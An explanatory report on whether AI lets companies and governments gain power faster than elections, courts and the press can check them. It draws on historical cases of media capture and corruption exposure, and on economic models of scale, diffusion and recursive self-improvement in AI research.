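# AI and the concentration of power: whether new channels of influence outrun the checks on them

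## What the question means

On 17 June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had lunch in the French Alps with the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies. Axios' *New global order* (2026) likened the scene to a meeting of heads of state. On 3 November, American voters rejected three candidates for Congress whom committees allied with the AI industry had paid to promote, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

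Both events bear on whether power will become more concentrated as artificial intelligence gives the companies that own it, and the governments that can command those companies, new ways to gain wealth and political influence. Some researchers expect power to gather in a few hands faster than elections, courts, newspapers and competitors can limit it. Others expect rivals, imitators and voters to keep up, partly because they have AI too. Their position is a form of pluralism, the view that power in a free society stays, or can stay, divided among many competing groups. The two events of 2026 don't show which group is right, partly because most of the candidates backed by the industry's main anti-regulation fund won, as NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported.

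### The models and who makes them

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts during training. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so an unchanged model can lose the label within months.

In late 2026, American companies build most of the leading AI models. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by WGAU, counted OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the most powerful AI companies. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them. The report also listed smaller labs at the G7 lunch, including Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France and Sakana AI from Japan. The top group is small partly because models are expensive to train. xAI's Grok 4, the most expensive model at that point, cost $480 million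 to train, according to an estimate cited in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile that Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar wrote for the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

Most frontier models run only on computers that their makers control or rent, and customers use them over the internet. The maker can change the model, raise its price or switch it off. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter the model, and no one can recall the copies. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI build many of the best-known open-weight models, and Mistral has published several. How far these models lag behind the frontier matters a good deal to the argument, because one company cannot easily restrict a capability that anyone can download.

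### Power, channels and checks

Power is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not, or to decide matters that bind them. The first half of that definition comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl, who proposed it in 1957 with the sociologist Max Weber's older definition in mind. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, a proposal by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues for measuring who holds power over AI, recounts how later critics widened Dahl's definition. Some added the power to keep a matter from coming up for decision, and others the power to shape what people want. Both fit the definition used here. Someone who keeps a bill from reaching a vote has decided a matter that binds others, and someone who shapes voters' wishes gets them to do what they otherwise would not. The second kind is much harder to observe because nobody resists.

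Kim and colleagues also warn against the common mistake of measuring power only by counting resources such as money. A rich man who spends his fortune on yachts decides very little for other people. He lacks a channel of influence, which is a specific route that turns a resource (money, labour, information or force) into power over decisions.

Power concentration is a rise in the share of important decisions made by a small group that others cannot overrule or remove. Whether others can overrule or remove the group matters as much as its share of decisions. A government with a large majority may decide nearly everything for four years, but voters can still dismiss it. A check is anything that lets others limit, correct or remove a holder of power, such as a rival firm, a newspaper, a court or an election.

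Because concentration concerns shares of power, one group's gain is another's loss. Gautam Mukunda, a Bloomberg columnist, makes a broader claim in The Star's *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too*: everyone can become wealthier, but not everyone can become more powerful. Whether that is true depends on how power is defined. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define it as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. By that definition, a technology could make everybody more powerful at once by helping each person get more of what they want done. It could not give everybody a larger share of the decisions that bind all of them. So AI might greatly increase what ordinary people can do for themselves while their say in public affairs shrinks, and evidence that they can do more would not show that they have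 kept their say.

### Economic and political power

Economic power comes from controlling something that others need in order to buy, sell or earn a living. Those who have it can set prices, hire or dismiss people, or refuse to supply them. Political power is the power to make and enforce rules, which bind even people who never agreed to them.

Economic and political power can each produce the other, as they did for the British East India Company, which Mukunda uses as a historical warning. In 1765 the company won the right to collect taxes in Bengal, which turned political authority into revenue. In the 1770s nearly a quarter of the members of the House of Commons owned its stock or were paid by it, which turned that revenue into influence in Parliament.

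The lunch at the G7 meeting in Évian-les-Bains gave the heads of AI labs access to government leaders, which is a channel of influence. Exame's *No encontro do G7, Claude e ChatGPT entram na mesa dos líderes* (2026) called the lunch the first time that the heads of the largest labs had formally sat at the leaders' table, and noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came at the personal invitation of the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." Access becomes power when a government does something it otherwise would not have done. Axios confirmed speeches and a round of one-to-one meetings, in which leaders told Altman that they wanted the AI companies as dependable partners, but it did not confirm any particular concession.

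The Trump administration, on the other hand, had used power in the plainest sense only days before. WGAU reported that the administration barred all non-Americans from Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing an unspecified national security concern, and that the company had to suspend the models for every customer.

Whether the order checked power or concentrated it depends on whose power one is counting, because AI companies can lose power without everyone else gaining it. The order was a check on Anthropic, but it also meant that a foreign government had decided what software a Canadian hospital or ministry could use. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, concluded that countries need to "build out and diversify". Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reported that American policy increasingly determines who in the world can use the most advanced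 models. Hadshar sees the same difficulty in proposed remedies, since more government oversight of AI companies might stop an executive from seizing power but make it easier for an official to do so.

### The channels in dispute

Five channels carry most of the argument about AI.

- An owner or ruler who can replace workers and officials with AI systems no longer needs the cooperation of the people who used to do the work.
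- A company that leads the AI market can set the terms on which other firms and governments use a technology they have come to depend on.
- Anyone with enough computing power can use AI for persuasion, holding a separate, tailored conversation with each of millions of voters or with a single legislator.
- The maker of an AI assistant, a conversational product that answers questions and carries out tasks, has control over the answers and so over which facts and sources its users see.
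- AI fortunes also become political money, for instance through super PACs, which are US committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

Stead and Hobbs put armed force and surveillance under a separate heading. This report groups them with the replacement of officials, because a ruler has most reason to fear refusal from soldiers and police officers.

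### A comparison of two speeds

The claim that AI concentrates power means that those who own or command AI are gaining influence through these channels faster than checks limit or undo the gains. The claim can be false even if AI companies are gaining influence very quickly, as long as competitors and legislators are moving just as quickly. It can also be true when the companies' gains are modest, if the checks have mostly stopped working.

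A check must therefore come in time to protect people. The check on the East India Company came far too late for most of those who needed it. Britain nationalised the company and took over its lands and army after the Indian rebellion of 1857. By then, as The Star's columnist notes, the company had ruled much of India for about a century, and it had raised taxes during the famine of 1769 and 1770, which killed at least a million people.

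The two speeds also affect each other, which makes them harder to compare. A persuasion campaign that changes how people vote both uses a channel and weakens a check. A reporter who uses AI to search ten thousand pages of company records speeds up a check with the technology that the company sells. The speeds also lack a common unit, since election spending is measured in dollars and the length of a lawsuit in years. One can still observe the outcomes of particular contests, above all whether people who hold power through AI still lose some that they badly want to win, and how long that takes.

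### Three strengths of the claim

People who argue about AI and power often have quite different predictions in mind. The weakest is that power becomes somewhat more unequal, with large companies and rich donors getting more of what they want, while elections and courts can still overrule them. Hadshar said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that if AI never advanced beyond its current level, she would worry only about moderate concentration of this sort, within the range history has already seen.

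A stronger prediction is that a few firms or states will dominate. Hadshar describes a version of concentrated power in which a fairly broad set of organisations become the new powers and democratic elections no longer matter much. Those organisations could still compete, sometimes fiercely, but most people would have no control over any of them.

The extreme prediction, as Hadshar defines it in the 80,000 Hours profile, is that a small number of people end up with "the power to make all of the important decisions about the future". Seizing control of one government would not meet this standard, she points out, because no single institution today makes all those decisions, not even the most powerful government. Stead and Hobbs define extreme concentration somewhat differently, as AI letting one actor or a small group severely disempower a majority of people, in a way that has become entrenched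 and that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. A few allied states could meet that definition without making all the important decisions.

Hadshar measures the distance to the extreme case from a baseline in which no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%. The figure for countries is slightly too low. Statistics Times' *GDP of United States* (2026), using International Monetary Fund data from October 2025, puts the American share at about 26.1%, and Gallup also gives roughly 26%. For companies, she takes Walmart, the largest by revenue, and divides its $680 billion by a world GDP of $110 trillion to get about 0.6%. If anything, this overstates Walmart's share, because revenue includes what the company pays its suppliers, while GDP counts only the value each producer adds.

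Neither correction changes the result much. Measured by income, the world is a long way from control by one company or country. As Hadshar says, it is also a long way from equality, since almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Income is also only a proxy for what her definition describes. A firm with a tiny share of world GDP could be enormously powerful if governments could not function without its software.

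Evidence for a weaker prediction does not establish a stronger one. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of AI computing capacity. These figures are strong evidence that a few firms dominate the supply of AI hardware. To show that the firms will dominate public decisions, one would have to show that they can turn their market position into rules that bind others, and that governments cannot stop them. To show that a handful of people will decide everything, one would also have to show that the firms and states will stop checking one another, and that very few people inside them will control them.

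An election defeat for the AI industry is evidence against the claim that it already controls elections, but the industry could still have more influence than it had two years earlier. The defeat is even weaker evidence about the extreme prediction, which Hadshar ties to future systems able to do most or all human work. Neither today's market shares nor today's election results can show whether that prediction is right.

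## How the spread of information has limited power

The people who own or command AI may be gaining influence faster than others can check them. Whether they are depends partly on how well and how quickly those checks worked before AI. Most of the checks require information, because voters, judges and opposition politicians cannot act against an abuse they have never heard of. A ruler may therefore be able to avoid being checked just by controlling what these people hear.

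### From an abuse to a remedy

Information limits power in five steps. Someone discovers an abuse, and someone publishes it. Enough people learn of it to matter. Those people coordinate, for example by voting for the same opponent or protesting in the same square. Then an institution, such as an election or a court, lets them remove the official responsible or undo the decision.

A failure at any step can protect the official. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) describes how the Brazilian town of São Francisco do Conde paid a firm R$5 million for a road of about nine kilometres that should have cost R$1 million. The firm gave the mayor and his family an apartment worth R$600,000. Anyone in town could look at the road, but discovering the overpayment took federal auditors with access to the receipts.

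Coordination can fail even when everybody knows about the abuse. McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, explain this with an argument from the political scientist Barry Weingast. A citizen who protests alone achieves nothing, so she acts only if she expects many others to act too. She therefore has to know both what the government did and that other people know about it. She learns both from a broadcast that the whole country watches, whereas she may learn what happened from a rumour without knowing who else has heard. Elections make coordination easier, because everyone acts on the same day and a voter risks little by acting alone.

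### What Brazilian voters did with the audits

It is hard to measure how exposure affects politicians, because places with corrupt mayors or lively newspapers also differ in many other ways that affect elections. Brazil's federal government unintentionally avoided much of this problem. In 2003 it began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. It sent 10 to 15 auditors to each one for about ten days, then published a summary of the findings online and gave it to the media. Municipal elections took place in October 2004, in the middle of the programme.

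Ferraz and Finan could therefore compare two randomly assigned groups of first-term mayors, 205 whose audits came out before the election and 168 whose audits came out after it.

On average, mayors audited before the election were 3.6 percentage points less likely to win a second term, a gap small enough to be due to chance. But the average is probably the wrong measure. If voters already assume that their mayor steals a little, a report hurts him only when it is worse than they assumed, and a clean report should help him.

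The results roughly fit that explanation. Among mayors audited before the election, about 53% of those with a clean report were re-elected, compared with about 20% of those with three violations. Among mayors audited after the election, the re-election rate stayed near 40% at almost every level of corruption, as expected if voters did not yet know the findings. In Ferraz and Finan's preferred estimate, two reported violations reduced a mayor's chance of re-election by seven percentage points, and three reduced it by almost fourteen.

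The statistical support for these figures is weaker than the raw contrast suggests. The preferred estimate excludes eleven municipalities with more than five violations and is still significant only at the 10% level. When they are included, the estimated effect of each extra violation falls by almost half and could easily be due to chance. Ferraz and Finan treat the eleven as noise, which is reasonable for such a small and extreme group, but a sceptic could fairly want a larger sample.

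The evidence on local radio is firmer, and it distinguishes publishing a report from getting it to voters. The government published every report, but only 27% of the municipalities had a local AM station, the main source of local political news in smaller towns. A report of three violations lowered a mayor's chance of re-election by 16 points where there was one station and by less than 4 points where there was none. Radio also helped honest mayors, since a clean report in a town with a station raised the mayor's chance by 17 points. Stations were not randomly assigned to towns, but the pattern held when Ferraz and Finan allowed the audits to have different effects in richer, more literate or more politically competitive towns.

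Opposition candidates also helped spread the news. In Viçosa, in the state of Alagoas, the challenger handed out pamphlets about the audit and showed it on a large screen in the town centre. The mayor lost by 200 votes and blamed the auditors.

### How officials behave when people are watching

Removing a mayor does little for those who have already paid for his road, so exposure would do more good if the prospect of it changed how officials behave. Snyder and Strömberg, in *Press Coverage and Political Accountability*, looked for this effect in the US House of Representatives. They used the fact that newspaper markets rarely match congressional districts. As the Harvard blog post *Information and accountability* explains, the match is close if most people in a district read the same newspaper and most of that newspaper's readers live in the district. An editor then has good reason to cover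 the local representative. If the readers are spread over many districts, a story about any one representative is of little interest to most of them.

Redrawing congressional districts changes how well they match newspaper markets, for reasons that have little to do with how hard a representative works. Snyder and Strömberg found that people in areas with a poor match were less likely to recall their representative's name. Their representatives were less likely to appear as witnesses at congressional hearings and less likely to vote against their party, and their areas received less federal money. The difference in funding suggests that politicians work harder for people who can see what they do, though the extra money isn't clearly a gain for the country, since it may come at the expense of other districts.

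The match between districts and television markets had none of these effects. Snyder and Strömberg warned in 2010 that voters would learn less and politicians would answer to them less as local newspapers disappeared and the survivors covered larger areas. The problem may be worse at lower levels of government. Political Science Now's *How Local News Shapes Local Politics*, a summary of later research on American state legislatures, calls voters' knowledge of their state legislators "dismally low".

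Uganda is the most famous case of officials responding to publicity, though the size of the effect is disputed. The central government paid primary schools a grant for each pupil through local officials. In *Local Capture*, Reinikka and Svensson (2004) surveyed the schools and found that between 1991 and 1995 the average school received 13% of what it was due, and most received nothing. Local officials and politicians kept most of the money, and schools in poorer communities lost more of their grants.

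At the end of 1997, Uganda's government began publishing the amounts and dates of its transfers to schools in national newspapers, so that parents and head teachers could ask where the money had gone. *The Power of Information* (Reinikka and Svensson, 2004) reports that the share officials kept fell from 80% in 1995 to under 20% in 2001.

The government made other changes in the same years, so comparing results before and after the campaign cannot isolate the newspapers' effect. Reinikka and Svensson compared schools close to a newspaper outlet with schools further away, reasoning that staff at the closer schools were more likely to see the figures. According to Ferraz and Finan's summary of a later paper by the pair, the campaign raised the share of the grant that schools received by 13%, far less than the whole improvement.

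*Information Reduces Corruption and Improves Enrolment (But Not Schooling)* repeated the analysis and confirmed that the campaign reduced theft. It found a rise in enrolment only when using a better measure from the original pair's later work, and it could not confirm that pupils learned more. So publicity probably reduced theft in Uganda, but the fall from 80% to 20% is a poor guide to how much.

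### What it costs to buy silence

Officials who fear exposure can also try to stop publication. In media capture, the people the news is about control what outlets publish, through ownership, payment or pressure. *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models when a government can capture the media.

Suppose that several outlets have proof of a scandal and the government offers each of them money to keep quiet. If all the others have accepted, the last outlet would have the story to itself and earn the full value of the scoop in extra readers and advertising, so it will accept nothing less. Every outlet can reason this way about the others, so the government must pay each of them the full value, even though they would have to share it if they all published. If there are *n* outlets, the scoop is worth *s* and hiding the scandal is worth *V* to the government, silence costs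 *n* × *s*, and the government gains from buying it only if *V* is greater than that.

For example, suppose hiding the scandal is worth $50 million to the government and the scoop is worth $10 million. Silencing three outlets costs $30 million and leaves the government $20 million better off. Silencing ten costs $100 million, twice what the secret is worth, so the scandal comes out. The government breaks even at five outlets. The ten outlets together would lose only $10 million by keeping quiet, but the government would have to pay them ten times as much because it has to deal with each one separately.

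In this model, the price of silence depends on how many owners decide independently. If three companies bought the ten outlets, the price would fall back to $30 million, even though readers would still see ten names. The same calculation could apply to AI assistants if most people got their news through a few of them.

The model assumes that every outlet has the proof and that the government buys silence rather than forcing it. Neither assumption always holds. A scandal is cheap to hide if only one reporter knows about it, and a ruler who can jail an outlet's owner or take away her licence may not have to pay her as much as the scoop is worth.

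### The price list in Peru

Governments rarely leave records of what they paid for silence. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s, kept receipts, made people sign contracts and filmed himself handing over cash. McMillan and Zoido used these records to work out what he paid from 1998 to 2000, when his main aim was to get Fujimori a third term.

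Montesinos spent less than $300,000 a month on the politicians he needed for a majority in Congress. Judges cost him perhaps $250,000 a month, though McMillan and Zoido had to guess at some of the payments. Television cost more than $3 million a month. Of that, the channel with the largest audience received $1.5 million, about five times as much as all the politicians together. Another channel received $500,000 a month, and in return it let him review each day's news before it aired and promised to broadcast nothing on politics without his written approval.

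McMillan and Zoido explain most of the difference as Besley and Prat do. Fujimori's party held 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, so Montesinos needed only ten more votes. He paid twelve opposition members to change parties and five more to stay in their parties and inform for him. If one member asked for too much, he could turn to another. Three of the five Supreme Court judges gave him a majority there. He needed more than a majority of the television channels, because one popular channel could still have told the whole country what he was doing.

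The prices don't prove that television was the strongest check, because they also depended on who was being bribed. Station owners were richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars a month may not have interested them. McMillan and Zoido accept that this explains part of the gap in prices, but they note that the stations were deep in debt, which should have made their owners easier to bribe. Montesinos and his allies clearly thought that television mattered most. A general told a meeting in 1999, "If we do not control the television we do not do anything."

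Montesinos could also use force, but doing so provoked opposition. Baruch Ivcher, the main owner of Channel 2, later told a reporter that he had turned down an offer of $19 million for a veto over the channel's news. In 1997, after the channel reported on torture by intelligence agents and on Montesinos's income, the government took away Ivcher's citizenship and a friendly judge gave control of the channel to other shareholders. Peruvians demonstrated in Lima, and the US House of Representatives condemned the government.

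Montesinos never bought Channel N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of subscribers. He may have thought it harmless, or its owners may have refused to sell. On 14 September 2000, opposition politicians released a video of Montesinos paying a congressman to change sides. His bookkeeper had taken the tape from his office. Channel N showed the video repeatedly, and activists put up large screens in the streets for people who didn't subscribe. The other channels then broke ranks, and the government collapsed.

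A similar exposure failed in Ukraine the same year. An opposition politician released secret recordings of President Leonid Kuchma ordering officials to harass his opponents and manipulate the presidential election. Kuchma controlled the newspapers and television, so the transcripts spread over the internet. Thousands of people demonstrated, but Kuchma waited until they went home.

McMillan and Zoido mention several things that made Peru different. Economic growth had slowed, a rigged election had already led to protests, and viewers could see the money change hands. With only two countries to compare, it is hard to say which mattered most, but exposure alone was clearly not enough.

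### When one group controlled the wires or the airwaves

New communication technologies have also concentrated power, especially when a few people controlled them. In 1866 Western Union absorbed its two largest rivals and came to dominate the American telegraph. It formed an alliance with the Associated Press, which newspapers used to share the cost of gathering news. Western Union gave these newspapers favourable rates, and in return they did not use competing telegraph companies. This made it hard for other newspapers to get affordable news from distant cities, and for new telegraph companies to win the customers they most needed.

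The agency's power was primarily over newspapers, but it may have reached further. During the disputed presidential election of 1876, Democrats accused the agency of favouring the Republican candidate, Rutherford B. Hayes, and nicknamed it the "Hayesociated Press". Their accusations don't establish how many votes the agency's reports changed, if any.

Better evidence exists for radio in Germany. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared areas with and without radio reception. While the democratic Weimar government controlled political broadcasts, the Nazi vote grew more slowly in areas with reception. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, his party took over the broadcasts. An earlier version of the study estimated that the new broadcasts cancelled all of radio's effect against the Nazis "in just one month".

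The Weimar government used radio to defend democracy, but it also brought political radio news under government control, and Hitler's government inherited that control. When a check on power depends on a single controller, that controller can end it.

Radio gave the Nazis only limited power over opinion. Adena and colleagues found that Nazi broadcasts helped recruit party members and led ordinary people to denounce Jews to the authorities, but that the effect depended on the audience. Anti-Semitic propaganda worked best in places with a long history of anti-Semitism and backfired where there had been little.

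### How long the corrections took

The Brazilian audits covered spending from 2001 to 2003, and the election was in October 2004. A mayor who had stolen from his first day in office therefore faced voters less than four years later. He could not postpone the election, which probably explains much of why voters could respond so quickly.

Corrections without a fixed date took longer. Ugandan officials were keeping most of the school grants by 1991, but the newspaper campaign began at the end of 1997. Primary school in Uganda lasts seven years, so a child who started in 1991 could have finished before the campaign began.

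In Peru, Fujimori resigned about two months after Channel N showed the video, but he had already been president for ten years. Some people had known about the abuse for much of that time. In the first year of his presidency, retired generals warned American intelligence officers that the intelligence service was in effect running the state. His fall took so long because there was no proof that could reach the public.

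Control of the telegraph lasted longer still. Competing companies appeared in the 1880s, but Congress did not bring the telegraph under federal regulation until 1910, more than forty years after Western Union absorbed its main rivals. The Associated Press kept rules that helped its members shut out local competitors until the Supreme Court ruled against them in *Associated Press v. United States* in 1945. In Germany, foreign armies rather than any domestic check removed the Nazis, after twelve years and tens of millions of deaths.

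Checks were often slow before AI, so slow checks alone cannot show that AI has changed anything. The newer worry is that influence gained through AI could grow greatly between elections, or could help its holder prevent any correction, as control of the radio did in Germany. How quickly institutions respond now is a separate question that needs present-day evidence.

The historical cases probably make the older checks look faster than they were, because they include only abuses that were discovered and corrected. The lottery in Brazil gives some idea of how much goes undiscovered, because it selected towns for audit whether or not anyone suspected the mayor. Auditors reported corruption in at least 73% of the municipalities that Ferraz and Finan studied.

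## The case that a leader's advantage grows faster than know-how spreads

A check that takes years to work can be enough if the people it restrains gain power slowly. In his December 2025 essay *Balance of power*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gives a reason to expect faster gains. He thinks that size has long favoured whoever is already ahead, and that the forces that used to offset this advantage are weakening.

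### Why size alone has not won

Buterin starts with economies of scale, where an organisation with twice the resources of another makes more than twice the progress. Suppose one company has 200 units of money, staff and computers and its rival has 100. In a year the larger company adds 22 units and the smaller adds 10, so the ratio between them rises only from 2 to about 2.02. But the larger company starts the next year slightly further ahead and gains slightly more from its lead, so the gap keeps widening unless something opposes this.

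Many firms and empires have been much larger than their rivals, yet none has ended up with everything. Buterin gives two reasons. Large organisations are inefficient, because departments pursue their own aims and information gets lost between layers of management. Technology also spreads, because employees take what they know to new jobs and competitors study and copy successful products.

Automation weakens the first of these forces, since AI systems could do much of the work that now requires layers of staff. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecasts that the effective workforce of each leading American lab will grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI. A company that hired people at that rate would probably become unmanageable. Copies of one model don't have to be recruited and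 all start with the same training, but nobody yet knows how well hundreds of thousands of them would work together.

Buterin thinks ideas may spread more than they used to while control spreads less, because proprietary products let people use a technology without controlling it. A mill owner who bought a steam engine could take it apart, alter it and perhaps learn to build another, but a hospital that uses a frontier model over the internet can do none of this. Researchers everywhere could know roughly how the best AI works, and billions of people could use it, while a few companies still decided what it will and won't do.

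This argument rests on reasoning rather than measurement. The contrast with the past is also less sharp than it sounds, because Western Union's customers didn't control its wires either. Open-weight models are an exception to the extent that they keep up with the frontier.

### When a lead grows and when it shrinks

A toy model illustrates the comparison between scale and diffusion in exact terms. The model is not Buterin's, and its numbers do not come from data.

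Let *L* be the natural logarithm of the leader's resources divided by the follower's, so that *L* is zero when the two are equal. Let *s* be the return to scale, meaning the extra growth that the leader gets from being ahead, and let *d* be the rate of diffusion, meaning how quickly the follower closes the gap by copying. Then, with time *t* in years,

d*L*/d*t* = (*s* − *d*)*L*

Suppose the leader starts with 1.5 times the follower's resources, so *L* is about 0.41. If *s* is 0.3 and *d* is 0.5, being ahead adds about 12 percentage points a year to the leader's growth relative to the follower's, but copying subtracts about 20, so the gap narrows. If *s* is 0.6 and *d* is 0.2, being ahead adds about 24 points and copying subtracts about 8, so the gap widens.

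| Years | Leader's resources as a multiple of the follower's (*s* = 0.3, *d* = 0.5) | The same multiple (*s* = 0.6, *d* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 1.83 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 2.47 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 3.84 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 7.45 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 20.0 |

The leader's advantage grows in the right-hand column simply because *s* is larger than *d*. This doesn't require anyone to be more ambitious or less honest than in the middle column. The growth is slow at first. After two years the lead might look like ordinary commercial success, but a regulator who waited from the fourth year to the fifth would see the company's lead nearly triple.

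The outcome is very sensitive to the values of *s* and *d*. With *s* at 0.5 and *d* at 0.4, scale still outpaces diffusion, but a 1.5-fold lead grows to less than twofold after five years. Anyone making this case would therefore have to show that *s* is much larger than *d*, and nobody has measured either quantity for AI companies.

The model has only two competitors, so followers can't join forces. The follower can never overtake the leader, although this happens in real industries. The model also keeps *s* and *d* constant and has no ceiling, so running the right-hand column for ten years produces an absurd lead of about four billion to one. Most importantly, *L* measures resources rather than power, and the model omits courts, elections and governments, any of which might break up the leader or take its resources away.

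### A fixed delay and a widening gap

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes how a lead could widen even if size brought no advantage. Research effort is the total thinking that goes into new technology, and the human part of it grows by about 4% a year at most. For AI, the paper estimates that efficiency gains let the same computers run about ten times as many copies of an equally capable model each year, and that the supply of computing power for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together these would multiply AI research effort by 25 a year. Once AI research effort matches that of the world's human researchers, total research effort would start to grow far faster than it ever has.

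Growth could be faster still if AI systems improved AI itself. Better algorithms would make AI systems better at research, and those systems would then find even better algorithms, with no need for new chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a software feedback loop. The rapid progress that might follow is known as an intelligence explosion.

MacAskill and Moorhouse don't treat the explosion as certain. The first successful office photocopier, the Xerox 914 of 1959, saved its own designers some trips to the library and so presumably sped up work on the next photocopier, but no explosion followed. AI research could also lose momentum if the first generation of AI researchers doubled the performance of the next, but that generation managed only a 1.5-fold improvement, and later gains were smaller still. For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort must at least double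 the quality of the software, many times in a row. They put the chance of this at roughly even.

If growth accelerates, a leader's advantage can widen even if the follower doesn't slow down. In one worked example, two economies follow the same accelerating curve, with the follower one unit of time behind. The leader's economy is about 20 times as large as the follower's at time 1 and about 150 times as large at time 2. If both had grown at the same steady percentage rate, the ratio would have stayed constant. Counting the months one lab trails another could therefore miss a growing gap, because the same six-month lag could come to represent a much larger difference in what the two labs can do.

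Such a lead may be temporary because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse accept, no feedback loop can accelerate forever. When the leader reaches the flat part of the curve, the follower should get there one delay later, and the gap should mostly close. They argue that the leader could use the interval to make the gap permanent by buying up scarce minerals and sites for power stations, filing patents on an unprecedented scale or shaping regulation in its own favour. In the toy model, this would raise *s* and lower *d*. But each of those steps needs a court, a regulator or a seller to go along with it, so the argument for a permanent lead partly assumes that the checks will fail.

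### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

AI does much more of the labs' work than it used to. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how employees went from pasting short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write entire files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports Anthropic's claims that Claude models now write 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before early 2025, and that code output per person has risen eightfold. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on AI coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August, according to a company chart that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced.

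These figures measure activity, and an eightfold increase in code could come with a much smaller increase in discoveries. Direct tests of discovery have been less impressive. One uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. So far, 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, estimated that human contributors needed about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, for each 1% gain. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 to improve an already highly optimised version, enough to pay people for about four such gains. The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far.

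In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) model why this might happen. They compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low branches. The robot fills many baskets on its first day, so extrapolating from that day would badly overestimate the harvest.

In its safety assessment of Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, Anthropic similarly judged that the model does not cross the company's threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration" of research and is not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers. Anthropic is assessing itself, but its commercial incentives don't all favour a modest answer, since investors would like to hear that AI has started to accelerate its own development.

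In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the most careful attempt to say how strong the loop would have to be. They ask when acceleration would become self-sustaining, meaning that AI could keep speeding up AI progress without more human researchers or computing power. The answer depends on the product of three quantities.

- The return to research is how much faster algorithms improve as research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set this at 1.
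- The effect of better algorithms on capability comes to about 6.5, if one measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests. At that value, a tripling of efficiency adds about seven points.
- The effect of capability on research is how much one more point on the index raises research effort. Almost no direct evidence exists, so this is the unknown, *x*.

Acceleration sustains itself if 1 × 6.5 × *x* is greater than 1, so each extra point on the index must raise research effort by more than about 15% (*x* > 0.15).

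Recent experience suggests a lower figure. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey, the company's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive, which comes to 9% a point. Their productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold to reach 15% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers METR surveyed said AI made them only 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would come to 2% to 4% a point.

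The threshold is about as uncertain as the estimate, though. It relies on a finding that the efficiency of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, triples each year. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate by the researcher Anson Ho that the efficiency of the whole training process rises tenfold a year. If only that figure is changed in the formula, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the engineers' fourfold gain would pass it. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

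The 9% is also an average over a period in which the effect was probably rising. In Anthropic's tests of choosing the next step in a research project, its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models. The pace of new releases is weak evidence of whether a self-sustaining loop has started. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop rather like an epidemic, with a reproduction number that must exceed 1 for improvements to compound. In that model, the number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress speed up, and progress can be fast for other reasons while the number stays below 1.

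On balance the loop is probably still too weak to sustain itself, but a weak loop doesn't guarantee that followers will catch up. It may be weak partly because researchers need computers to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research computing on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If the need for experiments limits progress, the lab with the most computers has an advantage that clever AI researchers elsewhere cannot easily overcome. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that better algorithms have cut the computing needed for small training runs about 1.5-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold at the frontier. A small lab that copies a good idea may therefore gain less from it than the lab that invented it. This is perhaps the best empirical support for Buterin's view that the spread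 of ideas doesn't by itself spread power.

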